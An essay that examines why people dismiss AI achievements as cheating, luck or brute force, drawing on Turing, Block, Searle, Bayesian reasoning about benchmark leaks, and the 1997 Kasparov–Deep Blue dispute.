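# Why people dismiss AI achievements as cheating, luck or brute force, and what that does to public preparedness

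## What it means to say that an AI achievement does not count

Since the 1950s, computer programs have repeatedly done things that people thought needed human intelligence, from playing checkers to helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Each time, some observers have said that the achievement does not count, and some of them were right.

In June 2026, for example, a contributor to *History of AI and Internet*, a discussion on an internet history mailing list, wrote that large language models "do NOT think. Rather they COMPUTE." The contributor added that the models have no mind and that their developers train them to produce sentences that please people.

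A language model is a program whose developers have adjusted its internal numbers, often billions of them, until it predicts well which piece of text comes next in a very large collection of writing. It answers a question by predicting one piece, adding it to the text, and predicting again. Later, people rate its answers, and the developers adjust the numbers further toward the kind of answer people prefer. So the contributor had the mechanism roughly right, but we cannot tell from the mechanism alone whether a particular answer is correct, or whether the model could produce another like it later.

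### Five charges that people run together

People who dismiss AI achievements usually make several charges at once. In a thread under a post by the programmer Simon Willison, one writer claimed to create without plagiarism or fraud, and to add to human knowledge "rather than polluting it", and concluded that computers could never catch up. The comment combines an accusation of cheating, a judgement of worth and a claim about ability, and proving one would not prove the other two. Five such charges are common, and the truth of each depends on a different fact.

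Cheating is the easiest charge to define. It is true if the result came from something other than the ability on show, because a person secretly stepped in, the machine already had the answers, or it had an advantage that the rules denied to the other side. Language models are usually suspected of having memorised the answers, because they learn from so much public text. If questions or answers from a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks used to compare models, have got into the training data (researchers call this contamination), a high score may show only recall. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, worried about something close to this in a 1951 broadcast. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) quotes him on teachers who choose a machine's lessons so as to build a ready-made structure into it, which he thought "almost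 on a par with having a man inside the machine". Researchers can test for suspected help by removing it, for instance by writing new questions, and seeing whether the score drops. Unfair advantage is harder to judge because it depends on the purpose of the task. A calculator's speed is unfair in an arithmetic contest, but that doesn't matter to someone who just wants the sum done.

To call a success lucky is to make a claim about how the system would do on other occasions. The claim distinguishes performance, what a system does on one occasion, from competence, its underlying ability. Testing it requires the success rate over many comparable tasks, including unpublished attempts, because publishing only successes can hide a low rate. A system with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a probability of 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, of succeeding at least once in 50 independent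 attempts. An announcement of one such success would look just like an announcement from a system that succeeds every time.

Mathematics is a partial exception. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. If the proof passes, and the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, the theorem holds no matter how many failed drafts came first. Whether the AI was lucky then matters only for predicting whether it can prove the next theorem.

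Brute force means reaching a result by trying very many possibilities, or by using a great deal of computing power, rather than by selective insight. Critics said that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, won this way. Whether the charge is true depends on how many candidates the machine examined and how it picked them. Someone who tries all 10,000 settings of a four-dial bicycle lock will still open it, though they learn nothing about locks. Where the charge is true, it is mostly a reason to doubt that similar successes will follow on larger problems, since a ten-dial lock has ten billion settings and the same method would take up to a million times as long. The charge is harder to judge for agents, which are AI models that act in many steps with tools, alone or alongside other copies. If a thousand copies each try a few well-chosen ideas, it is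 unclear whether that counts as blind search.

Saying that a machine has "no real intelligence" can mean that it fails when the task changes a little, which anyone can test. A 2017 survey of the field, cited in Pamela McCorduck's memoir *This Could Be Important* (2019), acknowledged that the champion game programs of the day had this weakness. The phrase can also mean that nothing in the machine understands, whatever it does. *No Ghost in the Machine*, published in The American Scholar, argues this, starting from an old remark that a computer can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. On this view, computers will keep performing feats that look like thought, and those feats will show the progress of the people who give the orders. One can hold this view consistently, but then no achievement, however large, is evidence for or against understanding in the machine, so the view should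 not be presented as a comment on a particular result.

Saying that an achievement does not count can also mean that the result has no value, because it is wrong, already known or useless. None of these is much evidence about the machine's ability. A program that re-proves an old theorem adds nothing to mathematics but may still show considerable ability. Conversely, a drug found by blind screening cures people just as well as one found through skill.

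Some of the charges contradict each other, so a critic who makes all five against one result is almost certainly wrong about at least one of them. A machine that had memorised the answer would not have to search for it, and a search through every possibility depends very little on luck.

### The AI effect, and who actually said what

People keep changing what they mean by intelligence when they say that an AI achievement shows no real intelligence. They tend to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which is known as the AI effect.

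Gonçalves traces a closely related idea to a report Turing wrote in 1948. Turing held that whether people see intelligence in a thing depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One man might see it and another not, because "the second man would have found out the rules of its behaviour". Turing had been happy with chess as a first test of machine intelligence, but the following year his critics rejected it because it follows rules. Two of them, Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, wanted mastery of human language instead. Since no machine could yet play good chess, the critics were setting their standard in advance, as one would want them to, rather than changing it after a machine had met it.

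Turing answered them with the test now named after him, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), Deni Ellis Béchard observes that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the test that year and that this barely made the news.

The best-known statements of the AI effect date from the 1970s, or are said to, and their publication history is confused. Garson O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, listed fifteen of them in chronological order. McCorduck wrote in 1979 that every time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Writers often cite the line from the 2004 edition of her book *Machines Who Think*, which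 makes it look 25 years newer than it is.

A remark by the computer scientist Larry Tesler circulates in two wordings. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) credits him with "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", a line that the Jubilee Centre's *Thinking Critically About AI* attributes to Hofstadter. Tesler's *CV* gives the wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" and dates it to about 1970, though the earliest use of that wording in O'Toole's list is Kasparov's in 2017. Hofstadter's version is about how a research field uses its label, while Tesler's is about intelligence. Tesler explains that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe is unique to humans, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

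Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, came closer to Turing's explanation. He told *Wired* in 2002 that "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical", and that people then call it just a computation. A commenter in the Willison thread reports reacting this way. Their amazement at the GPT models ended when they read how the models work and how much data the models can memorise.

Michael Kearns, another computer scientist, suggested in a 2004 *Philadelphia Inquirer* article that people may want to keep a special role for humans. McCorduck suspected much the same from how furiously people argued about the subject. These are guesses about motive, mostly from people on one side of the dispute. Psychologists have since run experiments, some of which use the name "AI effect" for a related shift in what people call essentially human. Even if Kearns and McCorduck are right about motive,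 a critic with wounded pride can still be right about a machine. People can also worry about human specialness without denying what AI can do. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson supposes that AI could do just about any task as well as people can, and asks what would then remain special about them.

The evidence is thinnest for John McCarthy, one of the researchers who introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955. Books by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman all credit him with the complaint that as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore. O'Toole found that all three rely on one 2012 article by Moshe Vardi, and that the earliest attribution he could find, by Bertrand Meyer, dates from October 2011, just after McCarthy's death. Edward Geist reported in a 2016 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that McCarthy coined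 the name "AI effect", but none of O'Toole's fifteen statements contains the phrase. McCarthy may well have said both things, but nobody seems to have produced a text in which he says either.

Many of these sayings are only complaints about relabelling. In a conversation that the designer Maggie Appleton posted, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gives the example of driving directions. The phone finds the route with a classical AI algorithm from the late 1960s and early 1970s, and no one thinks of it as AI anymore. Drivers still trust the directions, so the change of label doesn't mean they underrate the technology.

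Changing the standard can also be reasonable. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) recounts that numerical calculation was prominent in intelligence tests such as Thurstone's of 1938, but psychologists gave it less weight after calculating machines spread. It attributes this to people reserving the word "intelligence" for what is both valuable and rare, since the machines had made calculation common. *AI Evaluation* (2014) offers a stronger defence. It argues that researchers built programs that solved tasks "without featuring intelligence", so success at those tasks had been a poor sign of intelligence from the start. If people picked chess because they assumed that only a generally clever mind could play it, it was sensible to give up that assumption when a machine that could do nothing else won.

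The field's record gave sceptics another reason to discount new achievements. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who saw a recurrent pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" in work on translation, game playing and problem solving. People who discounted a new demonstration in the 1960s because of this pattern were often right to do so.

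### The ELIZA effect

People also make the opposite mistake. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) defines the ELIZA effect as the tendency to attribute human characteristics such as intelligence or consciousness to AI systems that mimic human expression just well enough. The effect is named after ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published in 1966. Its most famous script, Doctor, imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning what the user typed into a question.

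In 1965, McCorduck was showing a visiting Soviet computer scientist, Andrei Yershov, around the department at Stanford when he sat down at the teletype to try the Doctor program. He typed that he was a bit tired from travelling, and the program responded with a question about his family. Yershov knew that no human was at the other end, but he began to type out his worries about his wife and children while the graduate students tried not to stare.

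Weizenbaum had been thinking about such reactions for some years. In a 1962 article about a program for the board game gomoku, which *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) reproduces in part, he sardonically proposed measuring an AI researcher's success as the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by how long they stay fooled. A program that fools 80% of people for ten minutes would score the same as one that fools 40% for twenty, regardless of what either program can do.

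Gonçalves calls the AI effect the "conceptual dual" of the ELIZA effect, and argues that Turing chose ordinary people as judges partly because he expected experts to explain intelligence away. Learning how a program works can correct the ELIZA effect, but it can also produce the AI effect. Learning how ELIZA worked corrected a user's impression because the program was only a few rules for rephrasing sentences. Learning how a language model works deflates that impression just as easily, but knowing that a program predicts text does not establish the limits of what it can do by predicting text, which only tests can find.

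### Discounting and denial

In this report, discounting means giving an AI result less weight as evidence of ability than its face value suggests, whether or not doing so is justified. Denial means continuing to discount a result after the stated reason for doing so has failed a test.

Some invented numbers show the difference between discounting a result and denying it. Suppose a capable system would pass a benchmark nine times in ten, and an incapable one once in ten. A pass is then nine times as likely from a capable system, so someone who began at even odds should end up 90% confident of the ability. Now suppose the answers leaked, so that even an incapable system would pass eight times in ten. The ratio falls from 9 to 9/8, and confidence after a pass should be about 53%. Someone who suspects a leak and drops most of the way from 90% to 53% is reasonably discounting the result. If an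 audit then finds no leak, and the system does as well on questions written after its training ended, staying near 53% because of the suspected leak would be denial.

Whether dismissal leaves a society unprepared depends on whether the achievement is real. A government is right to ignore a test score inflated by contamination, but if it also ignores scores that an audit has confirmed, it is planning for a weaker machine than the one that exists. A survey that finds the public unimpressed by AI cannot by itself distinguish justified from unjustified dismissal, because both kinds of respondent give the same answer.

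A critic may give up one reason for dismissing an achievement and produce another, conceding that the model did not memorise the answers but objecting that it only searched harder. This does not in itself amount to denial, because the new reason deserves its own test and the critic may even be learning. The critic may also be moving the goalposts, which means replacing a standard with a harder one after a machine has met it. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which is happening. A critic can help by naming the achievement that would count before any machine has managed it, as Jefferson and Polanyi did in 1949.

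## Arguments that the method can disqualify the result

Sometimes we stop treating a result as evidence of a person's ability once we learn how they got it. The philosopher Ned Block describes a man named Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays Black on one board and White on the other, and he copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, a trick he read about in a comic book. Anyone who saw only the moves would take Jones for a genius, but nobody would accuse them of moving the goalposts if they changed their mind after learning the trick.

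Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses the case to argue more generally that two systems could behave identically in every actual or possible situation, yet only one be intelligent, because of how each produces its behaviour. If Block is right, it is sensible for a critic to look past a machine's output to its method. It doesn't follow that every method people dismiss is like Jones's.

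### A machine that looks up its replies

Block's main example is a machine that would pass an hour-long conversation test. A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is huge but finite. In the example, programmers write down every conversation in which one party's replies all make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. The judge replies, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

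Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would never give a silly answer, because the programmers thought of every joke and argument before the conversation with the judge began.

People who cite the example against real AI systems tend to leave out two of Block's points. First, he does not require a machine to think as we do, and his argument rules out only one kind of process. He writes that if we met Martians who talked and traded with us but whose minds worked differently, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Second, he denies that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its makers. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own despite our parents' efforts. So a critic who uses Block's example against a language model has to show that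 the model retrieves stored replies.

A language model can't be producing its replies in long conversations Block's way, by looking them up in a table, because the table would be too big. Even if the judge had only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, which is far too few, there would be 1,000^27, or 10^81, possible sequences after 27 turns. That is more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion adjustable numbers, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). A model of that size can memorise many passages, but if it regularly gives a 27th reply that fits everything said before, it must be working the reply out somehow.

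In a reader comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026), the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that the size of the table is irrelevant once we know that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour. He adds that language models show such a system need not be larger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the argument was supposed to settle. Maudlin is more convincing when he says that we should use everything we know about where an output came from. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but should look more closely after hearing that the shop also sells wax fruit.

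*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes that the table shows what he wanted it to show. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If this is right, a good enough examiner could detect that lack without looking inside the machine.

### Searle's room and the known mechanism

John Searle's Chinese room, published in 1980, is more sweeping, because Searle meant it to cover every program however it works. He imagines himself in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle follows the rules, passes out the correct answers, and understands none of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in three steps:

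1. If the right program is enough for understanding, then there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore the right program is not enough for understanding.

Most of the debate has been over the second step. According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, like a processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and walk outside. He argued that he would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

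Defenders of the virtual mind reply object that running the program might create a second mind, distinct from Searle's, that does the understanding, much as a games console can run a character who knows things the console does not. David Cole argues that if someone outside asks the room in Chinese what it had for breakfast, the answer doesn't describe Searle's breakfast. A program could even answer as one person in Chinese and another in Korean, each denying that they know the other's language, and Searle can't be both.

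Philosophers have not settled this, but it matters less for judging AI achievements than it seems to. Searle stipulates that the answers are correct, so his argument, like the one in The American Scholar, is not about any particular result. Someone can accept his whole argument and still expect machines to take over every translator's job.

A more recent argument starts from the fact that people built these systems. In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to the same journal, Vannacci (2026) objected that we already know statistical prediction of the next piece of text produces the models' behaviour. Vannacci argued that this fully explains the behaviour, so we do not need intelligence to explain it.

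Text prediction produces a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones, so knowing that a model predicts text doesn't tell us how able it is. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson, who wrote the university's news release, that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. If Vannacci's rule applied to people too, a complete explanation of the brain would mean that people aren't intelligent. Vannacci avoids this by treating human intelligence as the source of the concept, but then people count as intelligent by definition, and it becomes harder for a machine to qualify as engineers understand it better.

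### What brute force can and cannot do

Block's table is impossible to build for the same reason that nobody can win at chess by trying every sequence of moves. Suppose a player has b legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts d moves, counting both sides. There are b positions after one move, b × b after two, and about b^d at the end, counting a position once for each order of moves that leads to it. In noughts and crosses, the choices shrink as the board fills up, so there are at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 sequences of moves. A laptop can try them all almost instantly.

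A chess player has about 35 moves to choose from each turn, and a game lasts about 80 moves, counting both players' moves. That gives roughly 10^123 possible sequences of moves. For Go, with about 250 choices each turn and games of about 150 moves, the number is roughly 10^360. A computer that had examined a trillion chess positions a second since the Big Bang would by now have looked about 19 moves ahead.

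Programs can safely skip some of this work, because once a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the others. In the best case this reduces b^d to about b^(d/2), but for chess that still leaves about 10^62. So every strong program has to stop before the game is over and evaluate the positions it has reached, and it usually has to choose which lines to search more deeply. Even Deep Blue, which examined far more positions than any human, worked this way. No chess or Go champion, human or machine, has ever won by exhaustive search. The charge of brute force can therefore only mean that the machine selected less well than a person and made up for it with speed.

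The computer scientist Rich Sutton thinks researchers should stop minding when computing power, rather than human insight, produces a result. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first tried to build in what human experts know, but general methods that made better use of growing computing power eventually did better. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. The lesson is bitter because researchers wanted their own insights to be what mattered. He recalls that when search won at chess, many of them objected that it was not a general strategy and not how people play.

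If Sutton is right, critics who expect a brute-force success to be a dead end have often been wrong. But search alone could not have produced these successes. In chess, looking one move further ahead without skipping any possibilities takes 35 times as much computing. If computing power doubled every two years, a program would gain that one extra move in about ten years. Learning helps because a program that has learned which moves are promising has fewer branches to follow. Much of what critics call brute force is computing power that developers used during training to make the later search more selective.

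If each attempt succeeds by luck with probability p, then k independent attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The earlier example of 50 attempts with a 5% chance each is one case of this formula. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts on average. In 3,000 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. (For any small p, about 3/p attempts give roughly the same chance.) A customer who then bought a single attempt would almost certainly see it fail.

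Making many attempts does not explain every success. If a program guesses blindly at a particular 20-digit number, p is 10^−20, and by the same formula a billion guesses would succeed with a probability of about one in 100 billion. Repetition helps only a system whose guesses are already fairly good, and raising p from 10^−20 to one in 1,000 may be most of the achievement. Success also depends on recognising the one good attempt. If a computer can check the answers, the system can do this itself, but if an expert reads through 3,000 drafts and picks the only one that works, much of the credit belongs to the expert.

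### Skill, generality and the name of the field

Sutton's lesson leads to a different worry. If developers can produce skill at almost anything with enough data and computing power, then skill is weak evidence of how well a system would cope with something new. François Chollet, an AI researcher, made this argument in 2019 in "On the Measure of Intelligence". The 2026 essay *Summits and Goalposts* explains that Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Two programs might play a board game equally well, one after 200 practice games and the other after 20 million. Tournament results wouldn't reveal this difference, but if the rules changed, the first program might recover in an afternoon while the second needed millions more games.

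The distinction is a good one, but the slow learner's skill is still real. Its developers have to train the program on the 20 million games only once, and can then copy it as often as they like. Chollet's argument gives reason to doubt that a success will carry over to fields where data are scarce, such as rare diseases, but very little reason to doubt the success itself.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a related argument in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), a reply to Chen and his colleagues. They grant that language models score highly on benchmarks and have even solved some open problems in mathematics, but deny that this amounts to general intelligence, by which they mean flexible competence across many settings, including unfamiliar ones. Benchmarks test narrow tasks, and developers increasingly train models on material that resembles the tests.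 Similar behaviour can also come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including pictures they had never seen, but this doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly.

Their best evidence comes from Loru and colleagues (2025), who had people and language models judge how reliable various news sources were. The verdicts often matched. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when the input flagged the uncertainty. I think this is a serious weakness in the models' behaviour. Loru and colleagues found it by comparing confidence as well as verdicts, so they did not need a theory of what goes on inside the models.

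The economic evidence in the same essay is weaker. The essay cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. But firms can be slow to adopt a tool that works, so AI could be capable and still have a small effect on the economy. The essay also cites two studies from 2023 on how few workplace tasks AI can do, but the dispute is about the models of 2026.

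Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that many high scores do not establish generality, but that doesn't invalidate any particular result. To disqualify a result by its method, a critic needs a case like one The Yale Review recounts from a 2018 paper. A neural network classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because photographs of malignant lesions often did. The method disqualifies this result because anyone who knows about the ruler can predict which patients the network will get wrong.

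This suggests that learning how a machine works should lower our opinion of its ability when that knowledge lets us predict where the machine will fail. Knowing about the ruler lets us do this, and so does knowing that a stored table runs out after an hour. Knowing how Searle's room works does not, because Searle stipulates that the room never fails.

Benchmarks could also be more informative. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a method by Zhou and colleagues (2026) that rates how much each test question demands of 18 capabilities, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. Readers can then see what the questions behind a score required, including whether a test of "reasoning" mostly required memory.

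The linguist Emily Bender raises a more basic objection in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the term has never named a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, transcribe speech and generate text, and she says the shared name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn anything. Chatbots add to the illusion through what she calls a parlor trick, which relies on the ELIZA effect, our tendency to make sense of language by imagining a mind behind it even when there is none.

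Bender is right that a success in protein science isn't evidence of what a chatbot can do, and for the same reason a chatbot's blunders aren't evidence against the protein program. Her further claim that these are all separate, purpose-built systems doesn't describe chatbots well, because one model can now converse, translate and write computer code. She also holds that claims about capabilities extrapolate from finite tests, and remain unsupported without a theory of how the system beats chance. That standard is too strict, because severe tests on new cases, which she also calls for, can establish that something works before anyone has a theory of it. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain for more than 70 years before anyone explained how.

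### Failures and unfamiliar methods

The skin-lesion network succeeded without the competence its users assumed it had. It is also possible to have the competence and still fail, as when a student who knows the material panics in an exam. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) observe that psychologists allow for both possibilities when they study people, but researchers who study language models nearly always allow only for success without competence. Millière and Rathkopf call the general fault anthropocentric bias and describe two forms of it.

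A model can have an ability and still fail a test of it. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the doors holds are old". But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few worked examples first, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. A model that fails a problem when it must answer at once may also solve it when allowed to write out its reasoning.

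The other form, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to assume that a method unlike ours can't be general. Suppose a network learns to add by a procedure that no schoolchild uses. It can add if the procedure works for numbers it has never seen, but not if it has only memorised a long list of sums. This is Block's distinction again, and it doesn't depend on resemblance to humans. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) argues that scholars in linguistics have been too quick to dismiss language models as mere records of usage. It reviews evidence that the models can learn the hierarchical structure of sentences even from about as much text as a child encounters.

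Scientists who study animals had names for similar mistakes long before chatbots. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see humanlike traits that other animals do have. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for measuring animals against an inflated picture of human performance. A critic makes the second mistake by faulting a model for changing its answer when someone rewords the question and assuming that people don't do the same. People often do, which is why pollsters worry about wording.

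Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect machines to keep making mistakes that people find ridiculous. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in many environments, and argue that there are too many possible goals and environments for a single scale to rank all minds. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot. Optical illusions show that humans have blind spots too, and nobody concludes from them that humans lack general intelligence. They also caution enthusiasts against inferring a broad, humanlike mind from a high IQ test score. A bizarre failure still matters a great deal to anyone who plans to use the system for the task it failed.

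### How much a suspicion should count

Critics usually suspect cheating but cannot prove it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much a suspicion should reduce confidence in a claim. The odds that the claim is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

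In this example with invented numbers, you give a system a 20% chance of having some ability before a test, which is odds of 1 to 4. A system with the ability passes 80% of the time, and one without it passes 4% of the time. If the answers haven't leaked, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 80/4 = 20, so the odds become 20 to 4, or 83%. Now suppose you thought before the test that there was a 10% chance the answers had leaked, in which case any system would pass. A system with the ability then passes with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82, and one without it passes with probability 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.136. The likelihood ratio drops to about 6, so after a pass you should think there is about a 60% chance that the system has the ability.

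| Suspected chance of a leak | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the ability after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20 | 83% |
| 1% | 16 | 80% |
| 10% | 6 | 60% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 30% |
| 100% | 1 | 20% |

Sceptics are right that even a small suspicion of leaked answers makes a pass surprisingly weak evidence of ability, because systems without the ability so rarely pass honestly that leaks would account for most of their passes. But even certainty that the answers leaked only returns belief in the ability to its initial 20%. A critic whose belief falls below that needs a further reason, for example that developers mostly leak answers when their systems can't pass without them. If an audit cuts the suspected chance of a leak from 50% to 1%, belief in the ability should rise from 30% to 80%.

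### When a standard may change

A test usually measures something easy to measure in place of what we care about, and we may not discover that it is a poor substitute until a machine passes it. *Summits and Goalposts* gives an example from a graduate seminar on friendship with chatbots. A student who had made friends online, entirely through text, realised they had all assumed that they would meet if one of them travelled near another's home. Nobody had needed to say so while all the friends were people. A human friend who came to town and stayed silent would have caused real hurt, so the student had not invented the requirement to exclude chatbots.

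The essay separates such discoveries from excuses using a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers calculated where an unseen planet should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe, by contrast, kept adding small circles to the planets' paths to fit observations they already had. Lakatos called the first kind of research programme progressive, because its revisions lead to new predictions, and the second kind degenerating.

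Chollet's own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus or ARC-AGI, does well by this standard. Its designers published each harder version while machines were still failing it, along with an account of the ability it was meant to measure. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 80% on the first version in late 2024. The second version, released in early 2025, was aimed at abilities such as combining several rules, and frontier models took about a year to approach human level on it. The third, released in March 2026, is interactive and requires a system to explore and set its own goals. Leading models scored below 1% on it that spring.

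A critic who announces tests in advance should also say what a pass would change, because otherwise the critic could keep announcing new tests and never concede anything. Someone who would be just as doubtful after a pass as before it is treating the pass as no evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1. So a change of standard is legitimate if the critic can say what the old test failed to measure, names a new test before any machine has passed it, and commits to changing their view if one does.

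People who defend AI systems need the same discipline, since they can explain away failures as easily as critics explain away successes. Webb and colleagues (2023) reported that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell (2024) scrambled the order of the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models do badly, and that counting is a different skill from drawing analogies. This reply is more than an excuse because it can be tested. If it is right, a model with a tool for counting should be able to solve the scrambled puzzles too.

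## Charges of cheating and luck in matches between humans and machines

A match between a person and a machine leaves a score and a record of every move, so we can check years later what people said about it at the time. The most famous dispute dates from May 1997, when Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a six-game match in New York to IBM's Deep Blue by 3½ points to 2½. He had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. In the rematch he won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last.

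IBM's computer made two strange moves against Kasparov, in different games. The one in game one was bad, and the one in game two was so good that Kasparov thought a person had chosen it. Many accounts describe only one mysterious move and say Kasparov accused IBM of cheating because it unsettled him.

### Game one: a bug

Deep Blue, playing Black, was losing game one when it moved a rook to d1 on move 44. Kasparov replied by pushing a pawn to one square from becoming a queen, and the game ended, according to the game record in Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*.

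Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, explained the rook move to the radio producer Stephanie Foo in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. The program had been considering a move that would have dragged the game out as long as possible, but at the last second a bug made it play a different one. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. His theory is that Kasparov came to overestimate the machine, so he didn't look for a draw in game two that he would otherwise have found.

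Campbell says he doesn't know whether this is true. Kasparov, through his aide Mig Greengard, called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on his later play. So the popular story that a bug beat Kasparov rests on a guess by one of his opponents.

### Game two: the accusation

In game two Deep Blue had White and the better position. After 35 moves it could have moved its queen to b6 and won two weak pawns. Chess programs of the time were notorious for grabbing material, and Kasparov hoped Deep Blue would take the pawns because that would have given him active pieces and a real chance to fight back. Instead Deep Blue exchanged a pair of pawns and then moved its bishop to e4, where it blocked the pawn advance Kasparov needed.

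Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, reproduces notes that the grandmaster John Nunn wrote in 1997. Nunn found it remarkable that Deep Blue did not go for the pawns, because most programs, including the leading ones Fritz and Hiarcs, did so without hesitation. Kasparov suspected that a strong human player had stepped in, which IBM denied. He had resigned after White's 45th move in a position that he might have drawn. Someone posted the saving idea, a queen move to e3, in an online chess group the same day.

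Kasparov reasoned that no machine would play like this, so a person must have done it. Later machines made it possible to check the first claim. Silver reports that three leading chess programs of 2015 all preferred Deep Blue's pawn exchange. His printed analysis from one of them, Komodo 8, covered about 686 million positions. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million a second, so it could have covered that many in under four seconds, although it searched less selectively. Silver also found that the queen move would have been fine if White had followed it with the bishop move instead of taking the pawns, so Deep Blue had more than one good option. Campbell had already said, in Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), that newer computers could reproduce practically every move Deep Blue played, given enough time.

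This evidence doesn't rule out human intervention in 1997, but it removes the reason Kasparov gave for believing it happened, so that move alone is not good evidence of cheating.

IBM invited suspicion by refusing a rematch, retiring the machine and being slow to publish the logs of the program's calculations. A commenter under Silver's article, who signed as Joel Benjamin (the name of the grandmaster who helped to train Deep Blue), attributes this to indifference, since IBM had nothing to gain from another match and wanted the expensive hardware for something else. The commenter also asks why the company should have to "prove a negative". Another reader replied that IBM could have edited the logs, and that only running the same machine again with the same settings would have settled the question. That reader is right that a rerun would have been the best test. But a company that had won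 honestly would also have had good reasons to refuse a rematch, so the refusal is very weak evidence of cheating.

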